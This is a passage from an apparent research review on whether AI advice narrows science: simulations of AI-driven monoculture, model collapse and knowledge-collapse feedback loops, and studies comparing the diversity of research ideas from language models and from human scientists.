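where dᵢ is one decision, S(dᵢ) is the set of K other decisions that affect it, and φᵢ is a randomly generated payoff between 0 and 1 for each combination of the two. The fitness is simply the average payoff. It is then rescaled so that the best strategy scores 1.

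If K is 0, a team can improve each decision separately and will reach the best strategy. The main results use a K of 9, which creates traps called local optima. Suppose a team tests drugs on cells for a day at a time. Testing on animals for a month would be better, but a day is too short for animals and a month is too long for cells. Changing either decision alone makes the strategy worse, so a team that makes one change at a time keeps its original strategy.

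In most of the reported runs, a team has a 10% chance each round of looking at the teams it is connected to and copying the most successful one if that would be an improvement. Otherwise it either asks the AI or tries changing one decision in its area of expertise, which covers 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 decisions. Teams accept only changes that raise their fitness, but a failed attempt still uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues had teams ask the AI in anywhere from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the rounds not spent copying, and ran each version 1,000 times.

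The AI advises on ten of the decisions, which represent computational work such as choosing a data-analysis method. In the basic version, it finds the team currently doing best and recommends that team's ten computational choices to whoever asks. It ignores the other ten decisions, such as how to recruit patients, even though they may determine whether the computational choices work.

The AI's effect depended on how far the problem could be split into a computational part and a non-computational part. When at least 80% of the links between decisions (counting each decision's link to itself) stayed within one part, communities with the AI found better strategies than those without it, especially at low to moderate use. When 70% or less did, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm.

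The AI reduced diversity by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity as the average number of decisions on which two teams differed, added up over the whole run. The reduction was larger for problems that split easily into parts, which were also the problems where the AI helped most, so a measured fall in diversity is poor evidence of harm by itself.

The harm had two causes. Teams that copied the leader early sometimes settled on a local optimum before anyone had found a better strategy, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. In problems that did not split easily, much of the advice was useless to the teams that received it. Rounds spent on rejected advice left fewer for exploring, so teams also had fewer good strategies to copy from one another.

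The AI brought large gains in the first tenth of a run whether teams had narrow or broad expertise. Teams with expertise in only 5 of the 20 decisions kept a small benefit to the end. But communities whose teams had expertise in 15 decisions often finished worse off than they would have without the AI, because they could have found better strategies themselves. If real communities behave like this, early productivity studies could show large benefits in the fields that will later lose the most.

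### Why personalised advice helped more than randomised advice

One proposed remedy for monoculture is to add randomness. In a second version of the simulation, the AI picked a team at random from the top ten and recommended that team's computational choices. For problems that split easily into parts, this preserved the AI's benefits even under heavy use. When the parts were closely linked, it did not help, because teams received different advice but most of it still suited someone else's project.

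In a personalised version, the AI looked at all 20 of a team's decisions and recommended the single computational change that would help that team most. Teams with different recruitment methods, for instance, could receive different advice about data analysis. This version worked for a much wider range of problems, including those where the basic AI did harm. At low rates of use, diversity stayed about the same as in communities without AI, or rose slightly.

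The personalised AI also changed one decision instead of ten and could suggest combinations that no team had tried. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore tested an AI that, like the basic one, copied all ten computational choices from an existing team, but picked the team whose choices would work best for the team asking. This AI also did substantially better than the basic one, so fitting the advice to the project was a main reason for the improvement.

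Randomised advice did slightly better only when the two parts of the problem were entirely separate. A team's other decisions then do not affect its computational ones, so there is little to personalise. The personalised AI also kept recommending the best immediate step, which could lead teams to the nearest local optimum. A version that recommended two changes at once did better. Both versions worked even better when the teams' own expertise was mostly in the decisions the AI could not help with.

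### How closely the simulation resembles real use

The most questionable assumption is that the basic AI copies the current leader. A language model has no list of which laboratories are ahead; it learns from text written months or years earlier and tends to repeat what is most common there. If the most common method is worse than the leader's, the simulation underestimates the harm. The simulated AI also updates its advice as soon as a new leader emerges, whereas a language model may keep recommending an outdated method until it searches recent papers or its developer releases a new version. Other mathematical models cover what happens when a language model's output becomes part of later training text.

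In another respect, the assumption is too pessimistic. The basic AI can recommend a set of computational choices only if some team has already adopted it, whereas a language model can suggest a combination that nobody has tried or bring in a method from another field. Whether the basic AI represents a language model fairly depends largely on how often this happens, which is an empirical question. The simulation also has only one AI. Several AIs would add variety to the extent that their recommendations differed, which researchers can measure.

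Real use probably falls between the basic and personalised versions. In OpenAI's study, scientists who asked ChatGPT about ideas usually brought a question or an idea of their own, so the model had some context. But the simulated personalised AI is given every decision a team has made and exactly how well each possible change would work. Scientists often leave out practical details they take for granted, and no language model can calculate the value of an experiment in advance. Fazelpour and colleagues found that a personalised AI that sometimes recommended a random change performed only slightly worse. They warn, however, that their results are not an endorsement of personalisation, which in practice could reinforce what scientists already believe.

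The simulated teams also see at once whether advice would improve their work, so they lose only one round to bad advice. A real biologist who asks for help with unfamiliar statistics may not notice that the recommended method is wrong until after the paper is published. Unsuitable advice is therefore likely to do more harm in practice than in the simulation.

On the other hand, the simulated teams have no reason to avoid a popular strategy, because each team's reward depends only on its own strategy. The model has no equivalent of the prize that led Kitcher's chemists to split between two methods. Real scientists who find that five rivals have received the same suggestion have good reason to try something else. That could weaken the monoculture considerably, unless they also feel pressure to publish quickly and find it easiest to follow the AI's recommendation.

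Finally, all 100 teams study the same problem, and in nearly every run they settle on the same strategy by the end, with or without the AI. The simulation models how a community chooses methods, so it has no bearing on which questions scientists take up. If malaria researchers all adopted the same method for testing drugs and used the time they saved to study ten neglected diseases, a model like this one would show only their agreement about the method.

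## Models of lasting loss: feedback between published work and later models

Scientists who follow a language model's advice write papers that later models learn from. This feedback loop is the main reason to suspect that narrowing could last, the sixth claim in the chain.

### How the loop would work

Suppose that one-fifth of the papers on a battery problem use sodium and the rest use lithium, and that the two are equally promising. Zhang and colleagues showed that training on people's ratings can lead a model to exaggerate such differences. If γ in their formula is 2, the model recommends sodium only 6% of the time. If every chemist follows its advice, 6% of new papers use sodium. A model trained only on those papers then recommends sodium 0.4% of the time, and another round nearly eliminates it. By then few chemists know how to work with sodium, so even someone who thinks of using it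 would find it hard to go back.

Published work can also affect models' answers without retraining, because many language models search for documents before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates models that retrieve text they wrote, and warns that articles written by people can have the same effect if the substance came from a model. If a chemist asked ChatGPT for the main approaches to a problem and then wrote a review article in their own words, software that detects AI-written text would not flag it.

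*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop involving null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Researchers seldom publish them, so language models are trained on few of them and propose them even less often than people do. Researchers who take their hypotheses from models may then publish even fewer.

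*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of AI in scholarly publishing, reports that AI-assisted text is entering the scientific record and that later AI systems are reusing that record, but that nobody has demonstrated the complete feedback loop. Repeating the loop also does not necessarily strengthen a model's preferences. In a repeated-citation experiment in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models' shared preferences for certain papers neither weakened nor strengthened.

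### Model collapse and the value of old data

The best-known research on this kind of feedback concerns model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. Later models predicted the real articles less well. Their output drifted towards text to which the first model gave a high probability, but it also contained errors that the first model would never have made.

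Rare items disappear first because every training set is a limited sample. If one paper in 100 mentions an approach, a random sample of 100 papers will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the approach can't reproduce it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the previous model's output, only one item eventually remains, even if every model learns its training data perfectly.

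That result depends on training each generation without the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). In their experiments with small language models trained on simple stories, errors stayed level or fell.

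They explained why with a series of simple linear models. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error as the one before, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data in generation i, and the error it adds is proportional to 1/i². The total is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

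Rare items can disappear even when average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved broad differences, such as gender, but the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which too much generated data made a model trained on the accumulated mixture perform worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research showing that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse.

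### Why new experiments may not restore neglected ideas

Science has both of these protections. Libraries keep old papers and laboratories produce new measurements, so scientific language models are unlikely to degenerate into nonsense. But in the research on model collapse, new real data come from the full range of what exists, whereas scientists collect data only on the questions they choose. If a thousand chemists test lithium batteries, their measurements are real but contain nothing about sodium batteries. New experiments are therefore better at correcting mistakes about popular subjects than at reviving neglected subjects.

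Keeping old papers in the training data also gives limited protection against a model that systematically favours common ideas. Suppose the battery model is trained on all papers to date, and each generation of chemists publishes the same number. Sodium's share of new papers then falls from 20% to 6%, 2%, 1% and 0.6% in successive generations. This is slower than when the old papers are left out of training, but sodium is still disappearing.

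Independent researchers make more difference. If half the chemists ignore the model and keep choosing sodium one-fifth of the time, sodium's share of new papers settles at about 11%. The strength of the model's preference is invented, but the example shows that narrowing can last without becoming total. How far it goes depends heavily on how many researchers choose their questions without the model.

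### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

In the battery example, nobody responds to the neglect of sodium. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asks what happens when people can profit from seeking out neglected knowledge.

Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for an AI answer, or do nothing. AI answers come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out over two-fifths of the curve. Public knowledge is the curve estimated from the latest 100 draws.

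People earn more if their draw moves public knowledge closer to the truth. They can't know in advance how useful a draw will be, so after each round they move their estimate of each source's value part of the way (5% in the main version) towards the value they just observed. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes public knowledge already covers the full range of ideas, which narrows its own search and the AI's answers.

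Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 if AI answers cost as much as full draws, 0.22 if they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they were half the price. By Peterson's calculation, a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

People's self-interest can prevent most of this loss. As fewer people look for rare knowledge, each discovery of it becomes more valuable, and people who quickly notice this go back to drawing on the full range of knowledge. Fast learning can make up for even a large discount on AI-provided knowledge. Little is lost if the AI leaves out only the rarest ideas, those more than two standard deviations from the mean. Without new generations, public knowledge still loses some of its tails, but the loss does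 not keep growing.

Scientists probably learn slowly in this sense. A chemist who tries sodium may wait years to find out whether it was worth trying, while a language model answers in seconds. The people in Peterson's model also earn their reward by improving public knowledge, but a real scientist may gain more from a quick, unremarkable paper.

Peterson's model is too pessimistic in other respects. Its public forgets everything but the last 100 draws, although Peterson argues that knowledge is as good as lost if nobody thinks it worth looking up. In the model, AI also makes only common knowledge easier to obtain, whereas a real language model can translate an obscure paper or explain an unfamiliar method. If it makes rare knowledge easier to obtain by the same amount, people have no new reason to neglect it.

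### Economic models of AI and shared knowledge

Society could also lose knowledge because people learn less when they have good advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and the patient. Working out a difficult case teaches the doctor about both, and what they learn about the disease eventually helps other doctors. But the doctor's reward comes mainly from treating the patient.

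If an AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to work the case out. Decisions improve at first, but doctors add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. If X is the precision of general knowledge and E is everyone's total effort, its precision in the next period is given by

1/X_next = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²,

where λ is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces and Σ² is the rate at which the world changes. As X falls, facts about the patient become less useful, because neither the doctor nor the AI can make sense of them without understanding the disease. Doctors then make even less effort, and X falls again.

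The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge, but the community always keeps some in the long run. If it is above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, even a well-informed community does. Better sharing of what people learn raises this threshold. Because long-run welfare is highest at an accuracy below the threshold, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a policy of making AI advice less precise.

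An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, argues that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties could keep people learning. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the one before. Robbins argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change the conclusions about when knowledge is stable.

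The model fits doctors and programmers better than it fits researchers, whose careers depend on producing general knowledge. It may still describe the know-how that laboratories pick up by accident. A biologist who spends a week working out why an experiment failed may notice something odd about the cells and turn it into a new question, but will miss it if a language model fixes the problem in a minute. Because everyone in the model is identical, it can explain how a community could come to know less, but not whether its members would study fewer things.

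Bao and colleagues simulate research more directly. They assume that AI lets scientists run more studies, but makes the errors in those studies more alike and hides null findings. Shared errors can outweigh the benefit of extra studies. By a standard formula, if single studies have an error variance of 1 and any two studies' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n studies has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n. For 20 independent studies, this variance is 0.05. For 100 studies with a correlation of 0.1, it is about 0.11, so the larger set gives a less reliable average.

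In the simulation, net knowledge is greatest at an intermediate level of AI use, and mature fields do best with less AI. Bao and colleagues describe the simulation as "a conceptual illustration rather than as evidence". Many models produce such a peak if the benefits of AI level off while its drawbacks keep increasing, so the peak does not show whether any real field uses too much or too little AI.

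### What could reverse the loss

Developers replace their models often, and a new model might bring new preferences, but this helps only if the new model learns from something the old one did not influence. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, simulate people who begin with one independent clue each and then repeatedly average their beliefs with their neighbours' and with those of an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs. Some ways of weighting people's beliefs reliably improve on having no AI if the AI updates slowly, but none does if it updates too fast, because it then mostly relearns what it has just taught. Separate AIs for separate topics do better than a single AI, because errors in one topic do not spread to the others.

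Nobody in that model receives new evidence after the start, whereas scientists run experiments all the time. But Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show that new evidence is not always enough. In their model, N − 1 people keep measuring the same quantity and telling an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports back. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier beliefs. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, the group becomes permanently confident in a false answer when

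(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough for the double counting to grow exponentially and swamp the new measurements, where 1 would mean trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The people in the model never talk to one another or check where the AI's answer came from, and scientists who read the original data would be much harder to mislead.

Evidence from real conversations gives this idea limited support. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in people's messages to ChatGPT fell after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases variety rose over time. A new version may also attract different users or encourage different uses, so feedback may not have caused these drops. Still, the results suggest that replacing a model will not reliably restore variety.

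Rewards for being different are more promising, as Peterson's model shows, but people must be able to see what is missing. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulations of Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning for oneself but leaves the population no better off. The paradox remained when they added an AI that learned from the population, but disappeared when they let people learn for themselves whenever a copied answer failed. Scientists can do the same when an experiment fails, but no failure alerts them to a question that nobody asks.

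Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that narrowing could lead to new variety. If AI describes every field in the same plain terms, researchers can more easily spot connections between fields, as when a team working on Alzheimer's notices that a candidate drug resembles one for cancer. Diversity would then fall at first and recover later. Ghafouri says the recovery depends on people treating AI output as raw material rather than as an answer, and offers the idea as a prediction for others to test.

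AI systems could also supply new knowledge. In the main version of the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, only people produce general knowledge. That assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems find proofs that computers can check. When the economists added a steady supply of general knowledge from AI, the worst outcome changed from no general knowledge to a low but positive amount.

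In most other sciences, new knowledge requires new measurements. Bao and colleagues argue that AI systems that can gather evidence are better able to extend the literature than those that only recombine published findings. But an automated laboratory would not help sodium research if a language model chose its experiments and kept choosing lithium. Bao and colleagues therefore want AI to seek out results that contradict its predictions, which would favor tests of what the literature has neglected.

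## Controlled tests: do models propose the same research ideas?

A language model that many scientists use narrows research only if it gives them similar advice. To test this second claim in the chain, researchers give language models the kind of material a scientist starts from, such as earlier papers or an unsolved puzzle, and compare the models' ideas with those of human experts.

### Original ideas that repeat

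Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) write or review research ideas. Reviewers rated the researchers' ideas 4.84 out of 10 for novelty on average, and a language model's ideas 5.64. The researchers may not have offered their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 who contributed ideas thought of them on the spot.

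The model did worse when it generated many ideas. Si and colleagues had it generate 4,000 on each topic, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8. Only about 200, or 5%, were not duplicates. The true number of distinct ideas is probably higher, because each new idea was compared with many earlier ones, and a score above 0.8 does not always mean that two ideas are the same. But new ideas became rarer as the model continued, and most of the later ones were repeats.

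*Artificial Hivemind* compared models using general prompts instead of scientific ones. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reports that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 other models and found one dominant image and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80% of answers and a weaver in 14%. In data from 43 of the original study's models, the figures were 90% and 3%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve subjects they tried. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well think of a river too.

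### The gaps that models see

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, directly compared human and model ideas that started from the same literature. They used 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from Nature Communications, a journal that covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model identified the main idea and the earlier studies that had most directly shaped it, about six on average. Nine other model settings then received only the titles and abstracts of those studies, and each proposed one new idea, with a motivation and a method.

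Chen and colleagues then had a language model classify each idea by its motivation and its method. The motivation could be a contradiction, a missing explanation, an unrealistic assumption, missing evidence, separate lines of research that someone could connect, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources such as money or data. The seven categories of method included combining existing approaches, proving something formally, taking measurements and building a tool. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and largely agreed with them.

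Two measures summarise the results. Normalised entropy measures how evenly a set of ideas is spread over the seven categories:

H = −(1/log₂ 7) Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of ideas in category c. It is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into the same one. Total variation distance compares the model's shares with the human shares, q(c):

TVD = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

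This is the proportion of a model's ideas that would have to move to another category to match the human distribution.

| | Published papers | Nine model settings |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of research | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Mainly combine existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalised entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

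The motivations in the published papers were about as varied as an even spread over six categories, compared with three or four for the models' ideas. The total variation distance between the models' motivations and those of the published papers ranged from 0.348 to 0.521. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was 0.400, nearly all of it because 52.2% of the model's ideas were about connecting separate lines of research, 40 percentage points more than in the published papers.

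Suppose six papers describe batteries that lose power in the cold. A chemist might propose replacing the component that fails, while a model would be more likely to propose one framework that unites the work on electrodes and electrolytes. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb for 34% of the ideas from two of the models but only 2% of the human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb for 9% of the human ideas and 1% of the models'.

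In an automatic rating, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the human ideas and less generic, but they still leaned heavily towards making connections. Consulting several models would not correct this, because all nine settings leaned the same way. Given the same papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced ideas with an average cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 between each model's ideas and the human ones.

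The design of the task may explain some of the difference. Asking for a new idea based on six papers encourages combining them, and the original prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas". Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording on two models. The share of ideas about making connections fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the neutral prompt still presented the papers as a set. A scientist who asks why an experiment failed would probably get fewer proposals to connect two bodies of research.

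Ideas about making connections became more common when the models had more background. In a test on 1,000 papers, the same two models read the earlier studies in full and wrote their own summaries to work from. The share of such ideas rose from 46% to 55% for Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The field made a larger difference. In machine learning, between 59% and 82% of the models' ideas were about making connections, compared with 14% of human ideas. For the papers from Nature Communications, the share was between 24% and 54% for the models and 10% for humans.

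### Hypotheses judged by the scientists who posed the puzzle

Bao and colleagues studied a later stage of research, when a scientist already has a puzzle and needs a hypothesis. They collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and social science. They used a language model to extract the puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses from each paper, and discarded cases where the background revealed the hypotheses. They then gave 26 models the puzzle and background and had them propose as many hypotheses as the authors had. The team invited 112,101 authors to judge five of the models' hypotheses about their own paper, and 6,749 took part.

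The survey also found that models rarely propose null hypotheses, which predict no effect. Authors proposed null hypotheses in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. In one example, social scientists predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not affect how they felt about the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted warmer feelings, while o3 predicted warmer feelings among weak partisans and colder ones among strong partisans.

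Some of this gap may come from what the authors knew. They often had preliminary results, and scientists sometimes write a hypothesis after seeing the data, so a few of their null hypotheses may have been findings restated as hypotheses. Longer extracts from the papers' introductions did not close the gap, nor did giving a model access to the web. The cause is unclear. Instruction-tuned versions of two small models proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than their base models, but the tuned version of a third proposed 3% more.

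To measure diversity, Bao and colleagues turned each hypothesis into an embedding and subtracted the embedding of its puzzle and background, which left an arrow from the puzzle to the proposed answer. They reduced these arrows to two or three dimensions and measured how widely they spread. Arrows from the seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, spread more widely than those from the 19 other models. The team found no significant difference in spread between the reasoning models and the human authors. The 19 other models also gave the most similar hypotheses when they worked on the same paper.

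This is encouraging, but it does not show that reasoning models are as varied as people. The test treated each of the seven models as one unit and all the human authors together as one more, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Bao and colleagues tested specifically whether the effect was negligible for three other findings, but not for this one. Each model also answered each puzzle only once, so the study can't show how many different hypotheses forty immunologists would receive if they all put the same puzzle to o3.

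### What scientists choose from a varied list

Even if a model offers varied hypotheses, scientists may keep choosing the same kind. The survey asked authors to rate each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they were to pursue it. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with only 0.12 for novelty. Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. The preference for probable hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive.

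Bao and colleagues suggest that such choices could explain why published research might contract even when models' suggestions are varied. If a hundred biologists agree about which ideas are likely, they could each receive a different list and still all pick the same idea. The preference for familiar ideas could have the opposite effect. If a specialist in gut bacteria and a specialist in hormones each choose the hypothesis closest to their own past work, neither explores much, but their research remains as different as before.

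The respondents said what they intended to do, and they knew the hypotheses came from AI. The team had also picked the five most dissimilar hypotheses for each paper, so a scientist using an ordinary chatbot would probably see a less varied list.

### Does reasoning widen or narrow the range?

Chen and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made the motivations behind ideas less varied when they switched on the thinking mode of two models and gave them the same papers as before. The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that were about connecting separate lines of research rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. The normalised entropy of its motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481, equivalent to going from about three and a half equally common categories to two and a half. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed in the same direction but by less, with the share rising from 52.2% to 59.1%.

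One explanation is that the studies tested different models. Bao and colleagues compared seven reasoning models, five of them from OpenAI, with entirely different models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, so differences in training could account for some of the reasoning models' wider spread. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better by turning a reasoning setting on and off in the same model, but they did this with only two models.

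The two studies also measured different things. If a model proposed connecting ageing with gut bacteria, then with sleep, then with immune cells, embeddings would place the three ideas far apart, but the classification would put them all in the same category. Reasoning could therefore lead a model to a wider range of substances and mechanisms while making it more likely to present each one as a missing connection. The tasks encourage this split, because a model given a fully stated problem only has to vary the answer, while a model given a set of papers must also decide what is missing from them.

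The field may also matter. For the papers from Nature Communications, reasoning made the motivations in the two models' ideas less varied but the methods slightly more varied. The normalised entropy of methods rose from 0.635 to 0.657 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.652 to 0.680 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In machine learning, which the survey deliberately left out, it fell for both. So the studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Reasoning seems more likely to help a scientist who wants a range of answers to an existing question than one who is looking for new questions. To settle the matter, someone would need to run the same models with and without reasoning on the same papers and apply both measures.

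### Three hundred proposals from one community of agents

In both studies, differences between the source papers ensured some variety in the models' ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed this source of variety. It had AI agents search the literature up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals in four areas of computer science, then compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The tests used six language models and produced more than 90,000 proposals.

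The agents worked in groups that wrote 300 proposals each, under four conditions. Some agents received only a description of the area. Others each received a particular topic. A third condition gave every agent the same list of popular tasks and methods, and a fourth combined individual topics with access to proposals that other agents had written. A language model then compared each proposal with similar ones on five points: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and plan. Zhong and colleagues defined idea diversity as the share of these elements that no similar proposal had in common, giving more weight to the elements that papers rarely share. These are the results for research on automating science:

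| What the agents received | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the area | 12.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| The same list of popular tasks and methods | 9.9% | 22.5% | 22.3% |
| An individual topic | 62.2% | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| An individual topic and other agents' proposals | 63.3% | 73.6% | 63.8% |

The human papers scored 87.5% on the same measure. The comparison probably favours the agents, because there were 1,136 human papers and a paper in a large collection is more likely to have a close neighbour. No group of agents reached the human level in any area, although K2 Horizon, a larger model, came within half a percentage point of it in machine learning systems.

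In a larger run with as many proposals as human papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with no assigned topic proposed work on 36 different tasks, while the human papers covered 200. The ten most common tasks accounted for 94% of the task labels on the agents' proposals and 44% of those on the papers. The agents proposed building benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, especially often.

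Yet these proposals repeated earlier research less than the human papers did. Zhong and colleagues checked DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research against the literature up to 2025. By weight, 10.3% of the elements of the human papers appeared in earlier papers, compared with 4.2% to 6.3% of the elements of the proposals. Like the four asthma proposals, they were further from past work but close to one another. Zhong and colleagues caution that this does not make the proposals more original, since many human papers continue a research group's own earlier project.

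The proposals also had little in common with what people went on to publish. Their average overlap with the ideas in the 2026 papers was only 18% of the overlap among those papers. Adding such proposals to a community's existing plans would widen its range of research. The range would shrink only if they replaced more varied human plans. The value of the additions depends on their quality. Eleven reviewers, who did not know which documents came from AI, scored the proposals' expected success at 50 out of 100 and the published papers' at 71. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47, compared with 54 for those with one.

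The reviewers were only partly blind, because they correctly guessed that a proposal came from AI in 86% of reviews. The human papers also had the advantage of describing work that somebody had completed and thought worth publishing. But judging ideas on paper may favour the models. Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Si and colleagues in which the early advantage of AI-generated ideas shrank once researchers carried them out.

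### What the tests leave out

Scientists rarely use a model the way these experiments do. Chen et al. and Bao et al. gave a model one prompt and took its first answer. A scientist can tell the model that its answer is obvious and ask for another. The agents in *IdeaTaste* could search and redraft, but no human steered them. Scientists also tend to bring their own questions or ideas, which their colleagues may not share.

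The models also lacked what scientists know from experience, such as which reagent spoils in summer or which result a rival laboratory could not reproduce. This knowledge differs between laboratories and is seldom published. It could make a model's advice more varied, but nobody has measured by how much in these experiments. The tests with extra background are only a rough guide to its effect. When Bao and colleagues replaced the short description of a puzzle with the paper's introduction, the models' hypotheses hardly changed. But an introduction mostly contains the same public information at greater length, whereas a notebook of failed experiments would give the model new information.

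Published papers are an imperfect standard for human ideas. Authors may change a paper's stated motivation once they know the results, and the ideas they abandon never appear. Some papers since 2023 may also contain ideas or wording from language models, which would make the difference between human and model ideas look smaller than it is. The human mix of ideas may not be the best one either. Specialists may connect separate fields too rarely because they read only their own journals. If so, a model that keeps suggesting connections could help correct this.

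The tests also compare a single model with thousands of people. One professor who had to produce 11,683 research ideas would probably become repetitive too. The results are therefore better evidence about what happens when a community relies on one source of ideas than about whether a model is less imaginative than a scientist. Averages also hide exceptional ideas, including those behind recent proofs found by AI.

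### Varied prompts and training for diversity

*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that developers would need to change how they train models to make answers more varied. Its evidence was that min-p sampling, a different way of drawing the next token, had reduced repetition only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the study never tested a change in training, and that min-p sampling probably doesn't increase diversity anyway. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased it. This makes sense if models can already give unusual answers, like the less common metaphors for time, but rarely do, because a user then needs only a way to elicit them.

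More varied answers are not always more useful. Many of the rare metaphors came from five models that offered several alternatives instead of choosing one. When a model did choose one, it was a river 85% of the time. A scientist who asks for ten hypotheses may likewise get one that the model presents as the obvious choice and nine that fill out the list. If every scientist then picks the obvious one, the longer list will not have widened the range of research.

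*IdeaTaste* shows that idea diversity depends on how the prompt is varied. Giving every agent the same list of crowded topics did little to increase diversity, even though agents could have used the list to avoid those topics. In the automated research results, giving each agent a different topic increased diversity several-fold. This fits the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, in which personalised advice preserved more variety. Showing agents other agents' proposals usually increased diversity by only a few percentage points. The clearest exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research.

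Prompting may be less effective at getting models to propose null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues doubt that asking for more of them would be enough, because a prediction that contradicts a field's expectations needs a stronger argument than one that confirms them. They would rather expand the training data to include laboratory notebooks, records of failed replications, and studies that journals accept before the results are known.

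Researchers have also developed ways to train models to produce more diverse and creative output, and Bao and colleagues suggest using their survey to test these methods on scientific hypotheses. The effect will depend on what the training rewards. Training a model to propose whatever scientists said they were willing to pursue would reward probable and familiar ideas, much as ordinary preference training rewards typical text. Rewarding hypotheses that differ from other good answers to the same puzzle would favor less familiar ideas, but developers would need a reliable way to tell good unusual hypotheses from bad ones.

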